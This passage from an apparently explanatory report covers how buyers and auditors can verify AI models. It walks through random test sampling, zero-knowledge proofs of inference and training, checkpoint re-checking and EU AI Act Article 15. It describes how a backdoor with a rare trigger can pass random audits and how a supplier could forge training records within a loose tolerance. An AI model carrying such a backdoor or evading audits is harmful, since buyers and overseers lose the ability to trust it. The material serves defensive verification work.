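and a model with a true error rate of t or less fails with at most the same probability. With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, this is less than 0.1%. If t is 5%, the model passes with up to 7% observed errors, and the auditor can conclude that the true rate is at most 9%. Luck and colleagues doubt that audits can safely reuse test data once the supplier has learned much of it, so each audit needs fresh examples.

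This order of steps ensures that the tester draws the inputs after the model is final, as random testing requires. As in random testing, though, a model that fails only on a rare trigger can pass without any cheating.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for language models and lets the auditor choose the test texts freely. The auditor could therefore include a suspected trigger, and the supplier would commit to the weights without knowing that it would be tested. For texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

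### Evidence about how the supplier trained the model

A supplier could also provide a proof of training. The supplier commits to a dataset and shows that the stated training procedure turns it into the committed weights. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the buyer can check this without seeing the data or the weights.

Such a proof would provide the missing evidence that the supplier trained the model as stated. If someone other than the supplier also chose the random numbers used in training, an attacker could plant a backdoor only through the training data.

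These proofs still require far too much computation for large models. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a modest image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. They avoid this computation by proving only how the finished model performs, so their method provides no evidence about how a defect could have entered.

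A verifier can instead check training records, which takes less work. The supplier saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, along with the data used between them. The verifier repeats parts of the training and compares the results with the saved versions. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) analyses checks that accept a recomputed checkpoint if it is within a distance ε of the original. Some tolerance is necessary because repeated training runs rarely match exactly, but a generous tolerance may let a supplier claim it used different data than it did. A verifier who repeats only a random tenth of the intervals between checkpoints also has a 90% chance of missing tampering confined to one interval.

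Neither a proof nor a record shows that the data was clean. Luck and colleagues show this with a scheme that proves a supplier trained with a method for protecting the privacy of individual records. A supplier who puts several copies of a person's record into the dataset weakens that person's protection, but the proof remains valid. The researchers suggest that each person could sign their own record so that the supplier can't add copies, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

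To check for backdoors, someone has to inspect the data itself. A commitment to the dataset prevents the supplier from swapping it once the inspector has chosen which records to read. Together with a proof of training, the commitment would tie the earlier certificate about poisoned fine-tuning examples to the exact weights in use.

### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning). The new dates for high-risk duties are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (National Law Review,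 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 15 does not require evidence that a model has no backdoor, or specify a miss rate, a family of triggers or a level of access for testers.
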